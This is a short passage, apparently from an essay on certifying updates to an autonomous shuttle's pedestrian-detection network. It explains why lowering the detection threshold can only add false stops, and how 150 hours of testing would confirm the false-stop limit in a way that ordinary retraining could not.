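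The shuttle's plan would therefore have to concentrate on changes that can't increase the number of misses. One is to lower the confidence threshold at which the network reports a pedestrian, say from 50 to 40 per cent. As long as the software doesn't discard one report because of another, every earlier report still goes out, so only false stops can become more frequent. The limit for false stops is one in 50 hours, and 150 hours without one would be enough to confirm, at 95 per cent confidence, that the shuttle meets it. An authority could approve that change in advance, but it couldn't responsibly do the same for an ordinary retraining.
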